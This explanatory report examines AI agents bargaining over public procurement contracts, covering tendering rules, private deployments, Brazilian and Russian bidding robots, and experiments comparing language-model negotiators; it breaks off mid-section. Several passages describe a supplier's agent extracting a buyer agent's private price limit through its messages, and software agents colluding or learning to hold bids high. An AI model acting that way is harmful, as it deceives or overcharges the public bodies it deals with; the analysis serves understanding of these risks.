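# Buyer and seller AI agents negotiating public contracts

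## How do public bodies buy, and which steps could AI agents take over?

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and building works by public bodies such as ministries, councils, hospitals and schools. In the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, it came to 12.7% of GDP and 29.9% of government spending in 2023, according to the OECD's *Size of public procurement*. Regional and local bodies do more than half of this buying. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2.6 trillion a year on procurement, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*.

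Most of this work is writing, reading, comparing and sometimes bargaining, and software can now do a fair amount of each. An AI agent is software that makes offers, bids or decisions for someone with little step-by-step supervision. It is built on a language model (an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary language) or on a learning algorithm. In agent-to-agent negotiation, software makes the offers for both the buyer and the supplier. Public bodies have barely begun to use it. The Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* lists 37 government uses of AI, including chatbots that explain the rules, tools that draft tender documents and models that flag suspicious bids, but none that bargains with a supplier. Almost all the evidence about such bargaining therefore comes from private purchasing, experiments and simulations, and it applies to public contracts only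 as far as the settings are similar.

### One purchase, from need to contract change

A hypothetical council buys road salt every month from a few qualified suppliers. British rules are a convenient guide to how it would do this, because the Procurement Act 2023 sets them out in one place and the government guidance *Competitive Tendering Procedures*, updated in May 2026, goes through them in order.

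The purchase starts with a statement of need, which sets out how many tonnes the council wants, what grade, and where and by when they must be delivered. Officials may then consult suppliers before they commit to a design. At this stage, a buyer's agent could send every firm the same questions, suppliers' agents could answer, and the buyer's agent could collate the replies. Nobody has named a price yet, but the questions can reveal the council's concerns. If its agent asks three times about emergency deliveries, suppliers can tell that the council is worried about needing them.

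Next the council publishes a tender notice, the formal call for bids, on a central digital platform. The notice and its attached documents must give suppliers enough information to prepare a bid. Some American cities already use language models to draft such documents, and companies sell suppliers AI tools that write bids. The second meeting point between buyer and supplier comes during the bidding period, when suppliers ask questions. The OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026) recommends answering these questions online and anonymously, so that bidders cannot identify each other.

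After the deadline, the council checks whether the law excludes any bidder and whether each can do the job, then scores the bids against the criteria it announced. It may reject a bid with an abnormally low price. The two sides' agents exchange no offers during this evaluation, but a buyer's agent that scores bids will read text that a supplier's agent wrote. The supplier therefore has a channel into the buyer's software even in a procedure without bargaining.

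If the notice provided for negotiation, the buyer and bidders can negotiate after the first bids, in one or more rounds. The UK guidance defines negotiation as discussion with a supplier "with a view to improving the content of tenders". At this stage, the two agents would bargain in the full sense, exchanging offers and counter-offers on price, delivery and payment.

The council then picks the winner, sends every bidder whose tender it assessed a summary explaining the result, publishes an award notice and waits at least eight working days before signing. Bargaining can resume after the signature, for example if fuel prices rise and the supplier asks for more money, or if a hard winter doubles the tonnage. These contract changes are easy to overlook, and they may suit software well because they are frequent, small and tedious. They also involve no rival bidders, so a supplier's agent could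 bid low to win and recover the difference later, a few percent at a time. The EU's proposed procurement law would let buyers change a contract by up to 15% of its initial value without a new procedure, according to *From three Directives to one Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

### Four ways of choosing the supplier

How much the agents communicate depends mostly on the procedure. In a sealed-bid tender, each supplier submits a bid that rivals cannot see before the deadline, and the buyer chooses. The UK's open procedure is a single-stage tender of this kind, in which any interested firm may bid. A supplier's agent submits only one bid, so its task is to predict what rivals will bid and undercut them by as little as possible.

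In a reverse auction, suppliers lower their prices as they see a running result, such as their current rank, and the buyer pays the winner. FELP's *Electronic auctions (e-auctions)* explains that, under the UK regulations that preceded the 2023 Act, a buyer could hold one only after a first assessment of the tenders, and only for things it could specify precisely. That included salt but not legal advice. The buyer's software mainly enforces the rules, while the suppliers' agents react to one another many times in an hour.

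In the negotiated procedure, bidders compete and also negotiate with the authority. In Britain it now falls under the "competitive flexible procedure", which authorities largely design for themselves. EU law has so far confined negotiation to particular procedures, but the Commission's proposal of September 2026 would allow it in all of them. Parliament and Council have yet to agree, and the rules would apply only two years after entering into force. Even so, public purchasing is moving toward more negotiation, just as software that can negotiate has become cheap.

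Public bodies often make small and repeated purchases through a framework agreement. They first agree general terms with several suppliers, then place individual orders, known as call-offs, usually after a short competition among those suppliers. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 2014 Chile's central purchasing body, ChileCompra, was handling about 810,000 purchase orders a year worth a total of $1.8 billion. That is roughly $2,200 an order, too little to justify an official spending hours on negotiation. An agent would cost almost nothing per order, so call-offs look like the most likely place for public buyers to try one. But Chile lowered prices without bargaining software. Competition at the ordering stage was weak until ChileCompra standardised its product categories and made suppliers compete, which brought prices up to 28% below market rates.

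### What a public buyer may not do

A council has to announce its criteria in advance and stick to them, whereas a private company can call its favourite supplier, drop another halfway through and change its criteria without telling anyone why. The council must also treat bidders alike. The EU's rules for defence contracts, in *Rules on Contracts*, forbid a buyer to share information during a negotiation in a way that favours some bidders over others. A human team negotiating with three suppliers needs some discipline to do this. An agent running three conversations in parallel would need to give each supplier the same facts, however cleverly one of them asked.

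Losing bidders that suspect discrimination or irregularities can also challenge the decision, according to the European Union's *Public contracts* page, and the waiting period before signature gives them time to do so. A council that let software negotiate would have to explain afterwards why the software conceded a point to one firm and refused it to another. The OECD therefore treats private firms' tools, such as the chatbot Walmart uses to negotiate with some suppliers, as inspiration that public offices may be unable to copy directly.

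This openness also has drawbacks. A supplier's agent can learn from the criteria exactly what earns points, and from past awards roughly what price wins. If a notice gives the value of a salt contract and the tonnage, for example, the agent can calculate the price per tonne. Britain publishes award data centrally but does not collect losing bids centrally, according to *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a paper by the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces UK competition law. Suppliers' agents can thus study every past winner, while the authority looking for collusion lacks the losing bids it most needs. According to the OECD, disclosure deters corruption by exposing officials to scrutiny, but detailed and early disclosure of bids also helps suppliers monitor each other. Software that reads every notice on the day it appears can do this monitoring at almost no cost.

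### How a negotiating agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into a negotiator, a developer connects it to ordinary software and writes instructions in plain language, such as "buy 200 tonnes for January, get the lowest price you can, and refer anything odd to an official". The instructions normally include the buyer's private limit, for example "never pay more than 100 a tonne". When the supplier's message arrives, the software adds it to the record of the conversation and passes the record and the instructions to the model, which writes a reply. Developers often ask for the reply in two parts: a message to the supplier, and an offer in fixed fields (price, tonnes, delivery date) that a program can read without interpreting prose.

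In a well-built system, a deal is concluded only when one agent issues a separate acceptance command that names the current offer. Conventional code can then block any price above the limit of 100, and either record a permitted deal or send it to a person for signature. This check is useful but crude, because it stops a deal at 105 but allows a terrible one at 99. The limit is also poorly protected if it sits in the same text as the supplier's messages and the model uses all of that text to write each reply, because then only the model's own behaviour keeps the number private.

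A fixed bidding script is much simpler. A supplier might program one to open at 90, drop by 2 whenever a rival undercuts it, and stop at 64. The script cannot discuss a late delivery, but an auditor can read its rule and know what it will do in any auction.

Q-learning sits somewhere else again. It is a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the payoff of each action in each situation. For a salt supplier, the situation might be last month's prices and the actions might be the possible bids from 60 to 100. The agent mostly picks the bid with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, sees what profit it makes, and corrects the estimate for the bid it chose:

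new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the supplier values the next period's profit relative to this one's. Suppose the estimate for bidding 70 is 5, the bid wins and earns 10 a tonne, and the best estimate for the next situation is 20. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.9, the new estimate is (1 − 0.1) × 5 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 20), or 7.3. The agent uses no language, and nobody tells it to undercut or to hold back. But the term with δ makes the estimate depend on what happens next month, including how rivals respond, so the agent can learn that a low bid now leads to lower prices later.

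### The price of salt, and two ways to overpay

Suppose that in the council's purchase, supplying a tonne costs the seller 60 and the council would pay at most 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. Bargaining divides the surplus, which is the gap of 40 between these prices. The buyer share is the fraction of the surplus that goes to the buyer. At a price of 70, the council keeps 30 of the 40, so the buyer share is 75%.

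If several suppliers all have costs of 60 and each pursues only its own profit in a single contest, a rival can profitably undercut any bid well above 60. The competitive price is therefore about 60, and nearly the whole surplus goes to the council. Real suppliers have different costs and don't know each other's exactly, so this price is an idealisation, but it gives a baseline for measuring an overcharge.

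The price can end up far above it when a single supplier's agent exploits the buyer's agent. Say the council is negotiating with one remaining firm, whose agent gets the council's agent to reveal its limit of 100, or bargains better, and closes at 96. The buyer share is 10%. The problem arises within that one conversation, and a more robust buyer's agent, or a second supplier to turn to, could have prevented it.

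Prices can also rise because of what several suppliers' agents do together, and in that case a better negotiator on the buyer's side may not help much. If the lowest bid is 90, the council pays 90 even if its agent leaks nothing and compares the offers perfectly. Such bids could result from bid rigging or tacit collusion. In bid rigging, the suppliers agree on who wins a tender or at what price. For example, their sales managers might settle that one firm wins January's tender at 90, while the others submit cover bids of 94 and 97 to make it look like a contest. In tacit collusion, the suppliers don't agree on anything or communicate. Each holds its price at 90 because it expects that cutting to 85 would win one month's tender and start a price war in the next.

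Human suppliers have rigged markets similar to the one for road salt. According to the CMA, four main British makers of a type of steel water tank met secretly from 2005 to 2012, marked each customer A, B or C according to who would "have" it, and kept a common price guide. The designated winner could offer a larger discount off the guide than the others. A buyer's negotiating agent would try to play suppliers off against each other, which is what the tank makers wanted to stop their customers doing. Road salt has most of the features that the OECD's guidelines on bid rigging (2025) associate with collusion: few sellers, identical goods, predictable and repeated tenders, and a strong focus on price.

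The cost of such agreements is uncertain because the successful ones stay hidden. According to research collected by the OECD and cited by the CMA, bid rigging can raise prices by 20% or more, and by as much as 60%. Other studies the CMA mentions put the increase at 6% to 48%. The CMA estimates that UK public bodies may lose £1 billion to £3.5 billion of the roughly £400 billion they spend each year, assuming that collusion affects 2% to 5% of spending and adds a 20% overcharge. This range is better read as an illustration than as a measurement, especially because the calculation starts from all procurement spending, including contracts that no one competed for. It also leaves out tacit collusion, which involves no agreement.

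## Where do buying and selling agents already deal with each other?

Buying and selling agents already deal with each other in private purchasing, mostly over freight and other routine orders. Governments have announced many AI agents for procurement, but none is publicly known to bargain with a supplier's agent. Suppliers have used software to bid for public contracts in Brazil's and Russia's online auctions for well over a decade, though those programs were far simpler than today's agents.

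### Supplier agents on a private platform

The most detailed figures come from Keelvar, whose platform runs sourcing events, each a competition in which a firm asks suppliers for quotes and chooses a supplier. *The Two-Sided Agentic Market* (Holland, 2026), written by Keelvar's founder and chief executive, reports that buyers' agents ran 90% of these events in the three months to July 2026. The agent takes the request from whoever needs the goods, chooses and invites suppliers, collects bids, tells bidders how they stand and recommends a winner. Half of all events finish within about two hours.

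Suppliers began answering through their own agents in December 2025, when Keelvar counted 74 such events. In July 2026 it counted 1,420, about 8% of that month's total. Growth was uneven. The average for May to July was 668 a month, so May and June together had only about 580 events. Holland calls the monthly figures "lumpy" because volumes jump when a single supplier switches on its agent for a whole category of goods. The forecast that more than half of Keelvar's events will have agents on both sides by the end of 2027 comes from the person selling the product and is based on eight months of uneven data.

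The count includes every event in which at least one supplier used an agent. Some of the 1,420 events may have had one agent bidding against several people, so the total doesn't measure how often rival suppliers' agents faced each other, which is what matters for collusion. Holland's figures cover volume and speed but not the prices buyers paid.

The supplier agents are fairly simple. A supplier encodes its pricing rules once, and its agent applies them to each request and revises the bid when the buyer's agent sends feedback. For example, a salt supplier might enter a base price of 66 a tonne, 3 more for delivery within a day, 2 less for orders above 500 tonnes, and a floor of 62. When a request arrives for 600 tonnes at normal speed, the agent bids 64. If the buyer's agent replies that this bid ranks second, the supplier's agent can lower it to 62. This is much closer to a fixed bidding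 script than to a language model negotiating. Holland defends the design by arguing that agents working at this scale need precision that language models cannot supply without structured data.

In its September 2026 essay *Agentic Procurement*, the investor Activant Capital writes that the market still lacks a seller's agent that answers a buyer's agent with a counteroffer. This is compatible with Keelvar's account if the two mean different things by "negotiation". Keelvar's supplier agents lower a price in response to a ranking or a target, but they don't propose, say, a longer contract in return for a better price, which is what Activant has in mind. Activant has a stake in its claim, since it invests in procurement software and presents the missing product as an opportunity.

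According to Holland, supplier agents are concentrated where requests are frequent, urgent and priced by formula. Frequent requests let the supplier recover the cost of setting up the agent. When requests are urgent, a firm that quotes within minutes, even at night or on a public holiday, wins orders that slower firms never see. With a pricing formula, such as a rate card plus a fuel surcharge, quoting takes more calculation than judgment. Freight, express parcels, repeat packaging orders and the small items that maintenance crews use up meet all three conditions. People still run about 1,700 events a month on the platform, mainly the large and strategic ones.

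### Walmart's and Maersk's negotiations with small suppliers

The best-known corporate negotiation systems automate only the buyer's side. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*. Hiring enough people to negotiate with them would have cost more than it gained. Walmart instead used Pactum's chatbot, which negotiates by text with a person at the supplier.

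According to Fortune (2021), before a negotiation starts, Pactum's experts ask the client what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these it would trade against each other, and which limits it will not cross. The chatbot then questions the supplier about its preferences and looks for the package of terms worth most to the client that the supplier would still find satisfactory. For example, a small firm short of cash might accept a lower price in return for faster payment. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, whose data run to mid-2023, described these tools as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same result. That may not be true of a newer system in which a language model chooses the offers.

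In Walmart's pilot, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 100 small suppliers invited, against a target of 20%. Negotiations took an average of 11 days, saved 1.5% and extended payment terms to an average of 35 days, according to results relayed in Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023). After Walmart expanded the system to larger suppliers and more countries, MIT Sloan Management Review put the average saving at 7% to 10%. In return, suppliers got concessions such as earlier payment or better termination terms, and 83% of those surveyed liked being able to make a counteroffer.

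These savings are hard to interpret. Buyers had generally offered such suppliers a standard contract without negotiating, so much of the gain may come from negotiating at all. A patient human might have done as well if anyone had been willing to pay for one. The figures also change as people repeat them. Activant Capital, relying on Pactum's material, gives an agreement rate of 68% and says that Walmart extended payment terms *by* 35 days on average, which differs from extending them *to* 35 days.

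Maersk, the Danish shipping company, offers a closer parallel to public buying. It uses a chatbot mainly for inland transport, where routes have too little traffic to justify a full auction. Maersk first chooses a supplier for a region, and the chatbot then negotiates each order with that supplier when a journey is needed. This resembles a public framework agreement with call-offs, although a framework often has several suppliers competing for each order, while Maersk's chatbot negotiates with only one.

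Companies give the software different amounts of authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert approves Maersk's final agreements, while Walmart lets software settle replenishment terms for some cheap, frequently bought goods without approval. By July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) listed Vodafone with them among companies running AI negotiators at scale. Pactum claims more than 50 corporate customers with $55 billion of "spend under management", but this total does not show how much of that spending the software negotiated. Honeywell, one of those customers, has run more than 2,500 negotiations.

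Together these cases show that thousands of small suppliers will bargain with an AI agent and a large buyer will let it sign for minor purchases. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when the supplier also uses one.

### What governments have announced, and what works

A few of the 37 government uses on the Open Contracting Partnership's July 2026 list come close to price negotiation but do not include it. The Dominican Republic's system searches its procurement catalogue for similar items and finds the highest and lowest market prices. A US tool called LaborMatch IQ helps officials research what services cost. An official could use a reference price from either tool in a negotiation, or give it to an agent as a limit, but neither tool makes offers. South Africa's treasury uses algorithms to score suppliers. Estonia's procurement chatbot, Jüri, resolves 83% of routine questions,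 and its designers deliberately kept automated decisions out of it. Other entries serve oversight, such as the South Korean system that looks for signs of bid rigging.

The United Arab Emirates has made the most far-reaching announcements. In May 2026 it launched a procurement agent, along with agents for tax audits, customer service and technical support, as part of a plan to deliver half of all government services through AI agents within two years. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes the procurement agent as helping purchasing teams by streamlining sourcing and improving workflows, and Middle East AI News' *UAE launches first cohort of AI agents for government services* gives an almost identical account. Neither article mentions offers to suppliers or dealings with suppliers' agents.

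Later reports don't change this picture much. In July, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* listed procurement among ten likely areas for early testing, which suggests that most of the work lay ahead. In August, Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project* (2026) said the four agents were operational and described the programme's principle as "human leads, AI enables".

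In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a subsidiary of the technology group G42, to introduce "negotiation copilots" and "virtual purchasing assistants" for repetitive orders. The announcement is in the future tense and doesn't explain what the copilots will do. A copilot ordinarily advises a person, who still does the negotiating. G42's description of Inception's earlier product for companies lists modules for finding suppliers, "autonomous sourcing", reading contracts and analysing spending, but no bargaining. The purchasing assistants may matter more here than the copilots, because they could become buying agents if the government let them ask sellers for better prices.

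In a US trial, the ATARC Agentic AI Lab had three AI agents evaluate a mock $8.5 million proposal for a data project at a fictitious agency. One checked it against federal purchasing regulations, another against executive orders, and the third assessed the technical content. They found gaps in the small-business subcontracting documents, security details and cost justification, and people made all the final decisions. The claim of proof in Nextgov's *Agentic AI just proved it can fix federal procurement* rests on this one invented proposal, with no error rate or comparison with human reviewers. The article is a commentary by the lab's two co-chairs, one of whom leads public-sector data and AI sales at Amazon Web Services. They also concede that the system needs a way to show how confident it is in each finding.

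Federal plans for AI in procurement are more ambitious than the tools now in use. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing office, asked vendors for ideas on how AI could automate buying decisions on up to half a trillion dollars of purchases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Powered Procurement Revamp on GSA’s To-Do List by December* (2025). A year later, GSA's *ATRW* (2026), a notice for a staff training session, described a government-wide AI platform that helps officials plan and carry out procurements. The United States still has no federal acquisition rule on AI in bid evaluation, as Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October.

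Expectations are more cautious elsewhere. The Finnish consultancy Gofore (2026) expects agents in public procurement, but "not as the first step". Russian legislators who visited the federal treasury in November 2026 discussed using AI to calculate building costs and find gaps in the law, and a committee chairman called AI an "auxiliary tool", according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Депутат Школкина рассказала, как ИИ-агенты трансформируют сферу госзакупок* (2026).

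### Bidding robots in Brazil and Russia

Suppliers began automating their bids before governments adopted agents. Brazil's federal government buys most ordinary goods and services through the *pregão eletrônico*, an online reverse auction. For years, each auction closed at a random moment within a window of up to 30 minutes, so that nobody could time a winning last bid. Some suppliers responded by using robots, simple programs that almost instantly undercut any rival's bid by a tiny amount.

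Speed alone gave these programs a large advantage. Suppose a program answers every rival bid in 0.2 seconds, while a person takes 6 seconds to answer the program. The program then holds the lowest bid for 6 of every 6.2 seconds, or about 97% of the time. Because the auction ends at a random moment, the program has roughly a 97% chance of winning if both are still bidding. It can win without having lower costs than the person, as long as it stays in the auction.

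In 2011 Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits federal spending, objected that bidding robots put other bidders at an unfair disadvantage and told the government to restore equal treatment. That December the planning ministry required each bidder to wait at least 20 seconds between its own bids, and it later added a gap of 3 seconds between bids from different firms. These rules slowed the robots without banning them. A 2019 decree addressed the problem more directly by giving people time to reply. In one of its auction formats, any bid in the last two minutes extends the auction by another two.

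The Brazilian dispute was about fairness between bidders, and the robots caused the problem without any agreement among suppliers. If anything, they bid against each other too aggressively, though undercutting by a cent at a time saves the buyer very little. The episode shows that under auction rules written for people, contracts can go to the supplier with the fastest software rather than the cheapest one.

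Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service has pursued suppliers that used auction robots to rig bids in public electronic auctions, where bidders lower a starting price in small steps. In a council's salt auction starting at 100, for example, two firms could agree that one robot will bid 99.5 and the other will bid only if an outsider appears. If no outsider appears, the council pays 99.5. If one does, both robots can start cutting prices at once, which discourages the outsider from bidding in later auctions.

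These are ordinary bid-rigging cases in which people made the agreement and software carried it out. They are not evidence that robots can learn to keep prices high by themselves. But a robot follows a cartel's plan more reliably than a sales manager who may be tempted to cheat, and it can watch for bidders outside the cartel in many auctions at once.

### Which public purchases are likely to come first

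Public buyers are most likely to try an agent on call-offs, and the first call-offs with agents on both sides will probably be for freight, parcels, fuel and maintenance supplies. The two agents would only have to settle price and delivery, and small orders limit the damage from a mistake. These purchases can meet all three of Holland's conditions, and Maersk already uses a chatbot to negotiate something similar.

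But not every framework needs an agent. The UAE's finance ministry has used framework agreements with accredited suppliers to cut the time to process catalogue items from more than 60 days to under 6 minutes, according to Mid-East.Info's *Ministry of Finance Wins Procurement Excellence Award at the World Procurement Awards* (2026). If a catalogue already fixes a good price for printer paper, bargaining over each order adds little. An agent is more useful when the price changes between orders, as it does for transport when fuel costs rise or fall.

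Suppliers also have more reason to set up an agent for a buyer that places many orders. A council that orders salt once a month gives them little reason, even if a cold snap makes some orders urgent. A central purchasing body can handle orders for hundreds of councils, and Chile's hundreds of thousands of small orders a year show how large the volume can be. The first public deployments are therefore more likely at national or regional purchasing bodies than at individual councils.

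Suppliers' agents will probably arrive before buyers' agents, since a firm can automate its bidding without a new law or a public consultation. British procurement guidance of March 2024 already covered the growing use of AI, particularly by suppliers, according to Local Government Lawyer. When public buyers add agents, these will most likely resemble Keelvar's software, which collects bids, shows each supplier its rank and requests a better price. Open-ended bargaining in ordinary language will probably come later because it is harder to audit and harder to keep equal between bidders. It will probably come even later for a hospital building or a ten-year IT contract, where one mistake could cost millions.

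## Who gets the better terms when two agents bargain?

In experiments, the better terms tend to go to the side whose agent can wait longer, makes a more aggressive opening offer or has been specially trained to bargain. The model's vendor also matters, sometimes more than its capability. This evidence comes from simulated trades and one office flea market, mostly with a single buyer and a single seller acting in good faith. For the road-salt council, that is like bargaining with one remaining supplier whose agent acts in good faith.

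### What theory predicts

The usual benchmark is a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. A buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, and each round of delay makes it worth less to both. Call the buyer's discount factor b and the supplier's s. If both know everything and calculate perfectly, a buyer that makes the first offer gets

buyer share = (1 − s) / (1 − b × s)

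To see why, let x be the buyer's share when the buyer proposes and y the supplier's share when the supplier proposes. The supplier will accept any offer worth at least as much as waiting one round and then getting y. So the buyer offers the supplier exactly s × y and keeps x = 1 − s × y. By the same reasoning, the supplier keeps y = 1 − b × x when it proposes. Solving the two equations gives the formula.

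If both discount factors are 0.9, a council that makes the first offer gets 53% of the surplus of 40 and pays about 79 a tonne. If the supplier needs cash quickly and its factor is only 0.4, the council gets 94% and pays 62.50. The supplier accepts because refusing would earn it 6.25 in the next round, which is worth only 2.50 to it now, no more than it earns by accepting. If the council's factor is 0.4 and the supplier's is 0.9, the price is 93.75. In this model, the ability to wait affects the price even though both sides agree in the first round.

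Real negotiators don't know each other's limits, and each has a reason to misstate its own. The council might pretend it can't pay more than 70 while the supplier pretends its costs are 80. If neither gives way, they miss a deal that would suit both at any price between 60 and 100. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal when both limits are private, unless an outsider subsidises it. Even perfect agents can therefore be expected to miss some worthwhile deals.

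### Nine models and a calculated benchmark

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models and compared them with a calculated equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side could improve on given what it has learned from the offers so far. In their game, a retailer's agent buys from a manufacturer's agent. Both know that each unit costs 30 to make and sells for 60 in the shop, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high (around 80 units) or low (around 40). The agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and they can argue in ordinary language. If they haven't agreed after ten rounds, both get nothing.

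A buyer with high demand wants to appear to have low demand so that it pays less. In the equilibrium, a seller that moves first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. A low-demand buyer refuses and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round two. A buyer that moves first reveals its demand through its offer, and the seller accepts immediately. Bargaining in this benchmark equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average.

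Liang and Xu tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Qwen). In the core experiment of 2,160 negotiations, the same model played both sides. The agents agreed in 98.9% of cases, and their contracts created 95.4% of the value of the best possible contracts. But they took 2.98 rounds on average. Part of the delay came from sellers that opened with about 60 units, the midpoint between high and low demand, instead of an offer that would separate the two kinds of buyer.

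With this delay counted at the discount factors in the prompts, the agents kept 66% of the possible value, compared with 96% for the benchmark. But a round takes software only seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test. The strongest models took the longest, 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest, and reached better contracts.

Some agents also accepted contracts that lost them money, although their instructions forbade it. This happened in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, in 0.6% between the middle tier and in none between the strongest. Nearly all the cases involved GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models that don't reason step by step before answering. Google's weakest model, which does reason this way, had a rate of 2.9%. In about four cases out of five, the buyer had overestimated its revenue, which is harder to calculate than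 the seller's costs because demand is uncertain. A council's agent has an easier task if it only has to compare a price with a limit of 100, but estimating how many tonnes the council will use in a winter is closer to the problem that the weak models got wrong.

### The vendor, the role and the pairing

With the same model on both sides, the average buyer share was 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Qwen. For road salt, those shares mean prices of 84, 80 and 72 a tonne, so a buyer ordering 200 tonnes would pay 2,400 more with OpenAI models than with Qwen models. Among the three Qwen models, the buyer share ranged from 53% for the weakest to 91% for the strongest, Qwen3-Max.

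A council chooses only its own agent, so it also needs to know how a model does against other vendors' models. Liang and Xu paired the three vendors' strongest models in both roles and ran 240 negotiations for each arrangement. The table gives the buyer share and the matching salt price for these negotiations and for the same-model games.

| Buyer's agent | GPT-5.2 sells | Gemini-3-Pro sells | Qwen3-Max sells |
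|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% (84.80) | 43% (82.80) | 66% (73.40) |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 54% (78.30) | 54% (78.40) | 79% (68.40) |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% (76.40) | 61% (75.50) | 91% (63.40) |

Each column shows one seller, and Qwen3-Max pays the least of any buyer in all of them. It is also by far the weakest seller. Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest model in mixed pairings, where it averaged 67% of the surplus as a buyer. But that average includes games against Qwen3-Max as the seller, which Qwen3-Max's own mixed-pairing average excludes because it faced itself only in same-model games. Against the same sellers, Qwen3-Max did better than Gemini-3-Pro, although its 5-point lead with GPT-5.2 as the seller is near the limit of what 240 negotiations can establish.

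Liang and Xu do not identify the cause of these differences, which could lie in the training data or in what each company rewarded during training. The transcripts do show that the models bargained differently. Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus, GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max as a seller mostly proposed its costs plus a margin. The vendors ranked in the same order when the agents could exchange only numbers. But when GPT-5-mini played both sides, banning messages raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51%.

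### Patience as an instruction

Each agent's prompt gave both sides' discount factors. Buyers got 71% of the surplus when the buyer had 0.9 and the seller 0.4, and 40% when the numbers were swapped. In equilibrium, they would get about 91% and 13%. In the salt example, the agents' prices would be about 72 and 84, compared with about 64 and 95 in theory. The more patient side got more, as expected, but the splits were closer to even than the theory predicts, which helps a side in a weak position and hurts one in a strong position.

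Liang and Xu call patience the strongest single influence on the split. It accounts for 90% of the variation their analysis explains, but the four factors they analyzed, which do not include the vendor, together explain only about 15% of the differences between deals.

A prompt can contain any discount factor, so an organisation could tell its agent to act as if delay reduced the value of a deal more or less than it really does. When the true discount factor was 0.9, no seller model gained on average from using a different one. Five of the nine buyer models did better with a lower one, although a lower factor would make them less patient and Rubinstein's formula gives no reason to expect that to help. These best settings were picked after the results were known, so they may not hold up in new negotiations. The other agent also saw the stated number and had no reason to doubt it, whereas a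 supplier that knows when the first frost is due might not believe a council that says it can wait all winter.

### The first price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament among five older models in which sellers did much better. The models held 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods, and neither side knew the other's limit. Average buyer shares ranged from 24% for Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash to 47% for OpenAI's o3, which would put salt at about 90 and 81 a tonne, respectively. The seller always named the first price. As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then conceded faster than any of them.

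In Liang and Xu's same-model games, buyers averaged 53.5%, and they knew the seller's costs. That knowledge probably explains part of the contrast, though the two experiments also differ in other ways. A council rarely knows what a tonne of salt costs its supplier, so in this respect the less favourable result is the better guide.

Conceding quickly didn't even help buyers reach agreement. Among buyers, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest and closed 86% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, while o3 conceded slowest and closed 98%.

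### Outmatched without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal strength by having them trade real belongings. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 69 of its employees an agent each, with $100 to spend. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then traded without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods in only one version, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

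For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 through Opus and for $38 through Haiku, to the same buyer. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which is not far from what chance would produce.

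Anthropic was testing its own products on its own staff, and the sums were small. But an official who approves an agent's deals would face the same difficulty, because a price of 84 a tonne looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know the supplier would have accepted 60.

Weaker agents also cost their users money in a simulation of consumer markets described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than in evenly matched negotiations, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. These may be similar amounts of money, because the first is a percentage of the price and the second a percentage of profit. At a salt price of 70, for example, 2% is 1.40 a tonne, which is also 14% of the supplier's profit of 10. In one case, an agent with a budget of $500 agreed to pay $900 for a phone that usually sold for $1,000.

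### What instructions can change

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices. Sellers who gave that instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher asking prices. Their instructions were brief because the interviews lasted less than ten minutes.

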